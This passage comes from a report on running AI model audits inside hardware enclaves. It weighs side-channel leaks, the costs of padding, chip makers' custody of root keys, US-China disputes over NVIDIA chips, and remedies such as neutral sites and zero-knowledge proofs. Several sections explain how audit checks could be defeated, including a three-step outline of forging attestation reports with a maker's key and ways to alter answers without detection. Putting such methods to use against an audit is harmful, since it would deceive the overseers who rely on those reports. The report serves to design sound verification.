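| CPU memory access patterns | Only by exposing their key | Perhaps | Perhaps | Shown for CPU enclaves, not for an audit |
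| Contention between GPUs | No | No | Lengths and some refusals | None; staging buffers removed the signal |
| Contention within one GPU | No | Which known model | Lengths only | None |
| Rowhammer | Yes, if it reached HBM | Yes | Yes | None |

How much each leak matters depends on who holds the machine. A developer that hosts the audit already knows the architecture, so the overseer should concentrate on hiding lengths and timing. If the machine is at the overseer's site, the developer should worry more about its keys and the transfers that occur while the weights load.

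### What it costs to hide the signals

Exclusive use of the server removes the risk from other customers. In the running example, this would leave only the spare CPU capacity unused, because the audit already occupies all eight GPUs. Where tenants have to share a server, the operator can give them separate memory controllers. In Song and colleagues' tests, this cut the delay that revealed the other program from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 nanoseconds. Neither measure protects against the operator, whose software still runs on the host.

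Padding makes different activities look alike. Song and colleagues had a program keep 256 mebibytes of memory in constant use. Even an attacker who had adapted to this defense could then do no better than guess. They did not measure how much this padding would slow down a real model.

Padding answers takes more computation, because the GPU has to keep working for as long as the longest answer would take. If answers average 500 tokens and the enclave extends each one to 1,000, the 18-hour audit takes about 30 hours. Rounding each answer up to the next multiple of 250 tokens adds 125 tokens on average and brings the total to about 21 hours. An observer could then distinguish only four lengths, which reduces the leak from about six bits per answer to two. For most audits, this seems a better tradeoff than hiding the lengths completely.

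With fixed-rate output, the enclave sends packets of equal size at equal intervals, filled with random data when it has nothing to send. A channel between two VMs that sends one kilobyte 50 times a second would carry only about 3 gigabytes in 18 hours. That is plenty for text, but a 369-megabyte capture of activations would take two hours. This limited bandwidth is another reason to run probes beside the model and send only their scores.

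To hide the GPUs' power use in the same way, the enclave would have to fill idle periods with dummy prompts. The electricity is cheap, since eight H200s running at their full rating of 700 watts each use about 100 kilowatt-hours in 18 hours. Making the dummy work indistinguishable from real tests without delaying the agent is harder, and the parties would need to measure this on the actual server before relying on it.

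## Who has to trust the chip makers

Every defense described so far assumes the chip makers are honest. The certificates behind an attestation trace back to keys that NVIDIA, Intel and AMD control, and the firmware beneath the audit software is closed. An overseer can catch an operator who loads the wrong program but has no comparable check on the company that certified the chip. How much this matters depends on who takes part in the audit and which governments can give the chip makers orders.

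### What each company and government could do

| Party | Sign a false report | Read secrets | Withhold service |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | For the GPUs and switches | In GPU memory, through firmware it signs | Revoke keys or close its verification service |
| Intel or AMD | For the confidential VM, with any measurements | In the VM, through microcode or security firmware | Revoke keys or stop publishing the data verifiers need |
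| Chip foundry | Only if it copies keys during manufacture | Through altered circuits | Stop making chips |
| Cloud provider | Only with a stolen key, or if the parties rely on its attestation service | Through a physical attack, or with a maker's help | Switch the server off |
| Government | Whatever it can compel a company to sign | Whatever it can compel a company to read | Block exports, or order a company to stop |

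NVIDIA could sign firmware that copies weights from GPU memory, but the weights would still have to leave through links that the operator controls, so NVIDIA would need the operator's help or a slow covert channel. NVIDIA could alter the model's answers without the operator's help, because the GPU calculates them. Verifiers can make both attacks harder by accepting only firmware versions that many other customers run, but this would not help against a flaw in the fixed code that measures the firmware.

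TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs and AMD's server processors, is the least likely attacker. It could add a hidden circuit, but it would have to do so long before anyone knew which chips an audit would use. Copying keys would be easier if TSMC or a testing contractor helps load them onto the chips, but there is no clear public account of who handles NVIDIA's keys at that stage.

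Withholding service takes the least skill, but the victim notices at once. A government can do it by cutting off supply. According to the South Korean outlet iNews24, the US Commerce Department put two Singapore companies, the cloud provider Megaspeed and a subsidiary of Alibaba, on its export control list on November 23, 2026.

### Custody of the root keys

Gloria Z considers the makers' control of the keys the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. Anyone who holds a chip's private key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid reports without having the chip. An insider at a chip maker could do it in three steps:

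1. Generate a new key pair on an ordinary computer.
2. Use the maker's certification key to sign a statement that the public half belongs to a genuine chip.
3. Write a report with the approved measurements and the verifier's nonce, and sign it with the private half.

A fresh nonce does not stop the forger, who receives it and answers immediately. Companies usually keep their root keys offline, in tamper-resistant devices that several employees must unlock together. The authority that registers individual GPUs is more exposed, because it has to sign a certificate for every new chip.

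A register of known machines helps against forgery if it lists each chip's public key as well as its identifier. A forger can certify a new key under any identifier, but that key won't match the one the parties recorded when they installed the server. The parties would have to record the CPU's key again after each security update, because it depends on the firmware version.

This defense fails if the maker kept a copy of the chip's original private key. A physically unclonable function would remove that possibility by deriving the key from tiny, random differences in the chip's circuits that nobody can reproduce, so the maker never has to handle it. Gloria Z regards this as the main alternative to trusting the makers' custody. Using keys from several parties would at least spread the trust.

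### Does cheating take two companies?

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, and that a customer who thinks this unlikely can rely on the protection. The argument has some force, because the cloud company that runs the machine doesn't have the keys, and the chip maker that has them normally can't access the machine or its traffic.

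The cheap attacks on the memory bus already undermine this argument, because they let an operator act without the chip maker's help. Even if guards and seals prevent these attacks, someone forging a report doesn't need help from the cloud company that the parties hired. The forger only has to redirect the parties' connection to another server, which a telecommunications company or a state may be able to do.

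The argument also assumes that the two companies make separate decisions. As an illustration with invented numbers, let each have a 1% chance of agreeing to cheat. If the chances are independent, the probability that both agree is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If there is also a 1% chance that one government orders both companies to cooperate, the total risk rises about a hundredfold, to slightly more than 1%. Most of the risk then comes from the government, however honest the companies are.

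If the developer is also the cloud provider, as Google was in the Gemini evaluation, it needs only the chip maker's help. An audit on Google's confidential TPU would involve even less separation, because Google would also be the designer of the AI chip. AMD, which supplies the CPU, would be the only outside chip maker. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA supplies both the CPU and the GPU, though the operator may be an outside company.

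The chip maker has a good reason to refuse a developer who asks it for a forgery, because one proven forgery could ruin its confidential computing business with every other customer. That is a weaker reason to refuse a government, which may be able to compel the company to comply and forbid it to tell anyone.

### China's complaint about the H20

China's dispute with NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market under US export limits, shows how one state sees this risk. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors, which are hidden ways around a chip's protections. TRT World reports that the regulator pointed to US lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The regulator also said that US AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature.

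China summoned NVIDIA about two weeks after the US government let H20 sales resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

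In August 2025, NVIDIA published a longer denial in English and Chinese. It also urged US policymakers to drop proposals for built-in tracking or disabling functions, calling them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

No clear public evidence shows that the H20 has a back door, but NVIDIA can't easily prove that it has none, because outsiders can't inspect the firmware or the circuits. The accusation concerned tracking and shutdown, whereas an audit's secrecy depends on whether anyone can read the chip's memory, so a GPU that reported its location could still keep a model's weights secret.

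Although China has refused some NVIDIA hardware, in January 2026 it cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, the GPUs in the running example, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The H200's firmware is also closed, so the approval probably reflects China's need for computing power more than any new confidence in NVIDIA. Training a commercial model on a foreign chip also takes less trust than using the chip's attestation to check a rival's promises.

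### US proposals to locate chips

US lawmakers want location checks because they worry about smuggling. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options, none of which requires a remote shutdown function: periodic inspections, certification by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, or a "ping-based" location check through a trusted server.

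A ping-based check uses the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that returns after t milliseconds must have come from within

d = 100 × t kilometers

A reply in 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. The chip has to sign the reply with its own key so that a nearby computer cannot answer for a smuggled chip. The check therefore depends on the same certificates as attestation.

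Supporters consider the technology ready. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to working prototypes on the H100 and to the temperature and power data that chips already send. Industry associations reply that the technology is untested and needs validation "at a global deployment scale". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the bill's deadlines are too long and that operators could hide chips before a predictable inspection. Rehman, who has no legal training, was reading the March 2026 version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

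NVIDIA has moved from opposing hardware tracking to requiring software tracking. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that software experts think NVIDIA can build location checks without weakening its chips' security. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies specializing in AI hardware, must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool confirms each product's identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, iNews24 reports.

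Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips into China, but maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told him that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

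Scott also agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already accepted this and expected to release the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China objected to all three bills in July. An embassy spokesperson demanded that the United States stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

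The two governments agree on little here except that Washington has power over NVIDIA. Fleet Intelligence is a publicly disclosed tool, not evidence of a secret back door. But it does show that NVIDIA will change the terms for foreign customers under pressure from US officials, and a foreign overseer should expect that to happen again.

### A company and its own country's institute

When a US government institute audits a US developer's model, using an enclave adds little risk that the government will obtain the weights. The government could order NVIDIA or Intel to help it get them, but it could also order the developer to hand them over. The main difference is that the developer could go to court to contest an order it received, but might never learn of one sent to a chip maker.

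The institute's main concern is the developer. Frontier developers are among NVIDIA's most important customers, but NVIDIA would take a large risk for a modest reward if it forged a report for one of them. A developer that wants to cheat would find it easier to attack a server at its own site than to get NVIDIA's help. Current hardware is probably good enough for this audit if the institute controls physical access and runs its own verifier.

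The position is slightly different in a country without major chip makers. A British institute auditing a British developer would rely on US companies for its entire chain of certificates. Neither would have an advantage over the other, but both would be exposed to the US government.

### An audit by a foreign government

A foreign government that audits a US developer has a harder choice about whom to trust, because the US government has authority over the chip makers, the developer and usually the cloud company. If the US government wanted to obtain the overseer's tests, or wanted a favored US developer to pass, it could in principle compel every company whose cooperation it needed. The fact that cheating would require several companies to collude therefore gives the overseer almost no protection.

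How much this matters depends on how sensitive the tests are. Singapore's AI Safety Institute accepted US hardware and Google's cloud for its prompts about harmful content. Those prompts would presumably interest few intelligence agencies, but a test built from classified knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons would interest many. The simplest precaution is to run a test in the enclave only if the overseer could tolerate a leak of it.

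An overseer that moved the server abroad would still depend on NVIDIA. If it rented from a European neocloud, it would have to assume NVIDIA knows the machine's identity and location, and its verifier would still have to check with NVIDIA for revoked keys. The move would also expose the developer's weights to a physical attack by the foreign government.

### Mutual verification between rival states

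Suppose the United States and China agree to limits on their most advanced models, and each wants its agent to examine the other's. Gloria Z argues that relying only on chip makers from one country is probably unacceptable in this case. The opponent may own the building, have power over a chip maker and control large intelligence agencies. Physical attacks, which Intel and AMD exclude from their security promises, would be an obvious first choice.

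If both countries used American chips, China would have to depend on companies that its own regulator has accused. With Chinese chips, the United States would have to depend on Chinese companies. US export law would also limit which chips could be used in China. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, a server there would probably have to use H200s or something weaker, and H200s don't encrypt the traffic between GPUs.

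Even a perfect enclave would leave a large gap, because it says nothing about machines outside it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part performs

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

At that rate, it would take less than four months to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors would therefore need power meters, network monitoring and surprise checks as well. Gloria Z thinks this is harder than verifying nuclear agreements, because a model is only a collection of numbers that anyone can copy.

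| Audit | The developer must trust | The overseer must trust | Who can compel the makers | Is current hardware enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company, US institute | Its government not to obtain the weights secretly through a chip maker | Chip makers not to forge a report for a large customer | The US government, which can also compel the developer | Probably, with control of physical access |
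| US company, foreign government | The foreign government, if it holds the machine | US chip makers, the US government and usually a US cloud | The US government | Only for tests the overseer can afford to lose |
| Rival states | The makers, the other state's inspectors and whoever guards the site | The makers, and the host state if it holds the machine | Each state, for its own makers | No, not on its own |

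### Remedies that exist or nearly exist

Using independent verifiers and having outside parties rebuild the audit software is the cheapest remedy and is available now, but audits would still depend on the chip makers' root keys and closed firmware.

Open root-of-trust designs would shrink the part of the chip that nobody can inspect. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 to produce a shared, open design for the block of a processor that measures firmware and holds the chip's identity. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip. Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Most of the GPU components that protect an audit, including the memory firewall and the copy engines, would also stay closed unless NVIDIA published much more.

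A rough calculation shows the tradeoff in the Cambridge researchers' suggestion of repeating an audit on several makers' hardware. Suppose the parties use two makers' systems, and each has an independent 5% chance of betraying them. The probability that both produce a false result is

0.05² = 0.25%

But the probability that at least one leaks the weights or tests is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The approach therefore suits questions whose answers matter more than keeping the materials secret. It is also difficult, because few AI chips have a confidential mode and the developer would have to adapt its model to a second kind of chip. Repeating only a random sample of the answers would take less computation.

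Inspecting the chips provides only limited assurance. A Hopper GPU has about 80 billion transistors. Imaging them layer by layer destroys the chip, and inspectors would need NVIDIA's design files to know what to look for. They could image a few chips and use others from the same commercial stock for the audit, which would make it hard to prepare a special batch for the audit. This would not help if every chip had the same back door. Gloria Z points out that if an auditor gets access to the maker's factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor. Rival states could each send their own inspectors, if the makers and their governments allowed it.

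A guarded neutral site is the most promising remedy for rivals, because physical isolation provides some of the security that they would otherwise have to trust the chips for. The parties could put the server in a room with no outside connection, post guards from both sides and let only a short form leave. Even GPU firmware with a back door could not then send out 750 gigabytes of weights. The verifiers could fetch NVIDIA's revocation data before the room closed. Afterward, the parties could destroy the disks and circuit boards so nobody could recover data from them.

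The equipment would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is little for a state, but the building, guards and negotiations would cost more. A malicious GPU could still alter the answers if it somehow detected the audit. The US government would also keep some control over the site because it could refuse to license the chips. According to iNews24, NVIDIA plans to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide, so even letting Chinese inspectors connect to a server in a third country might require US permission.

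### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights, run the model and prove that an answer came from those weights. The overseer could check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof's validity depends on mathematics, so a chip maker could not forge one even with all its keys.

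Proving every answer in an audit would take too long to be practical. Gloria Z reports a slowdown of several orders of magnitude. In the 4,000-query audit budgeted earlier, the model takes about 11 hours to write its answers. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, proving all of them would take about 463 days on the same equipment.

The parties could prove a random sample instead. If a cheat altered a fraction f of the answers and the overseer checked k of them, the chance of detecting at least one false answer would be

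1 − (1 − f)^k

Forty proofs would have an 87% chance of catching a cheat that altered 5% of the answers. Generating them would take about 4.6 days, but this could be done after the audit, so the agent wouldn't have to wait. A cheat that altered a single decisive answer would probably go undetected.

Zero-knowledge proofs can replace trust in the hardware for the correctness of an answer, but they have a more basic limit. Whoever generates a proof has to see the prompt, so a developer that does this learns the overseer's test. A sensible combination would run the full audit in an enclave, then reveal a few dozen of the prompts to the developer so it can prove those answers. The enclave and the proof system would have to produce identical answers, which is difficult because GPUs round their results and proof systems usually work with whole numbers. There is no clear public evidence that anyone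 has done this with a model as large as the running example.

### Auditable hardware or commercial demand

Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem for using enclaves in AI governance. Reviewers can inspect and rebuild software, but they have to accept the maker's description of the chip. On this view, faster GPUs and tidier attestation formats don't solve the problem, and rival governments will need open designs and visible supply chains before they can rely on the results.

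Gloria Z is also fairly optimistic that commercial demand will solve much of the problem. Companies that sell private AI services need complete measurements, reproducible software and fast verification for their own products, and auditors can reuse that work. Components shared by parties that distrust each other tend to become open over time, as encryption methods and the Linux kernel did.

The two views are compatible if they apply to different opponents. Customers of a private chatbot want protection from the company that runs it and from the cloud provider that hosts it. They will pay for better software and perhaps for an open boot process, which should help with a domestic audit or a cautious foreign one. They have much less reason to pay for hardware that would withstand a state with power over NVIDIA. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from protection against such extreme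 opponents.

The H20 dispute was a rough test of what a powerful customer can obtain from NVIDIA. China could offer the company access to a very large market, but there is no public sign that it opened its firmware before China approved the H200 purchases.
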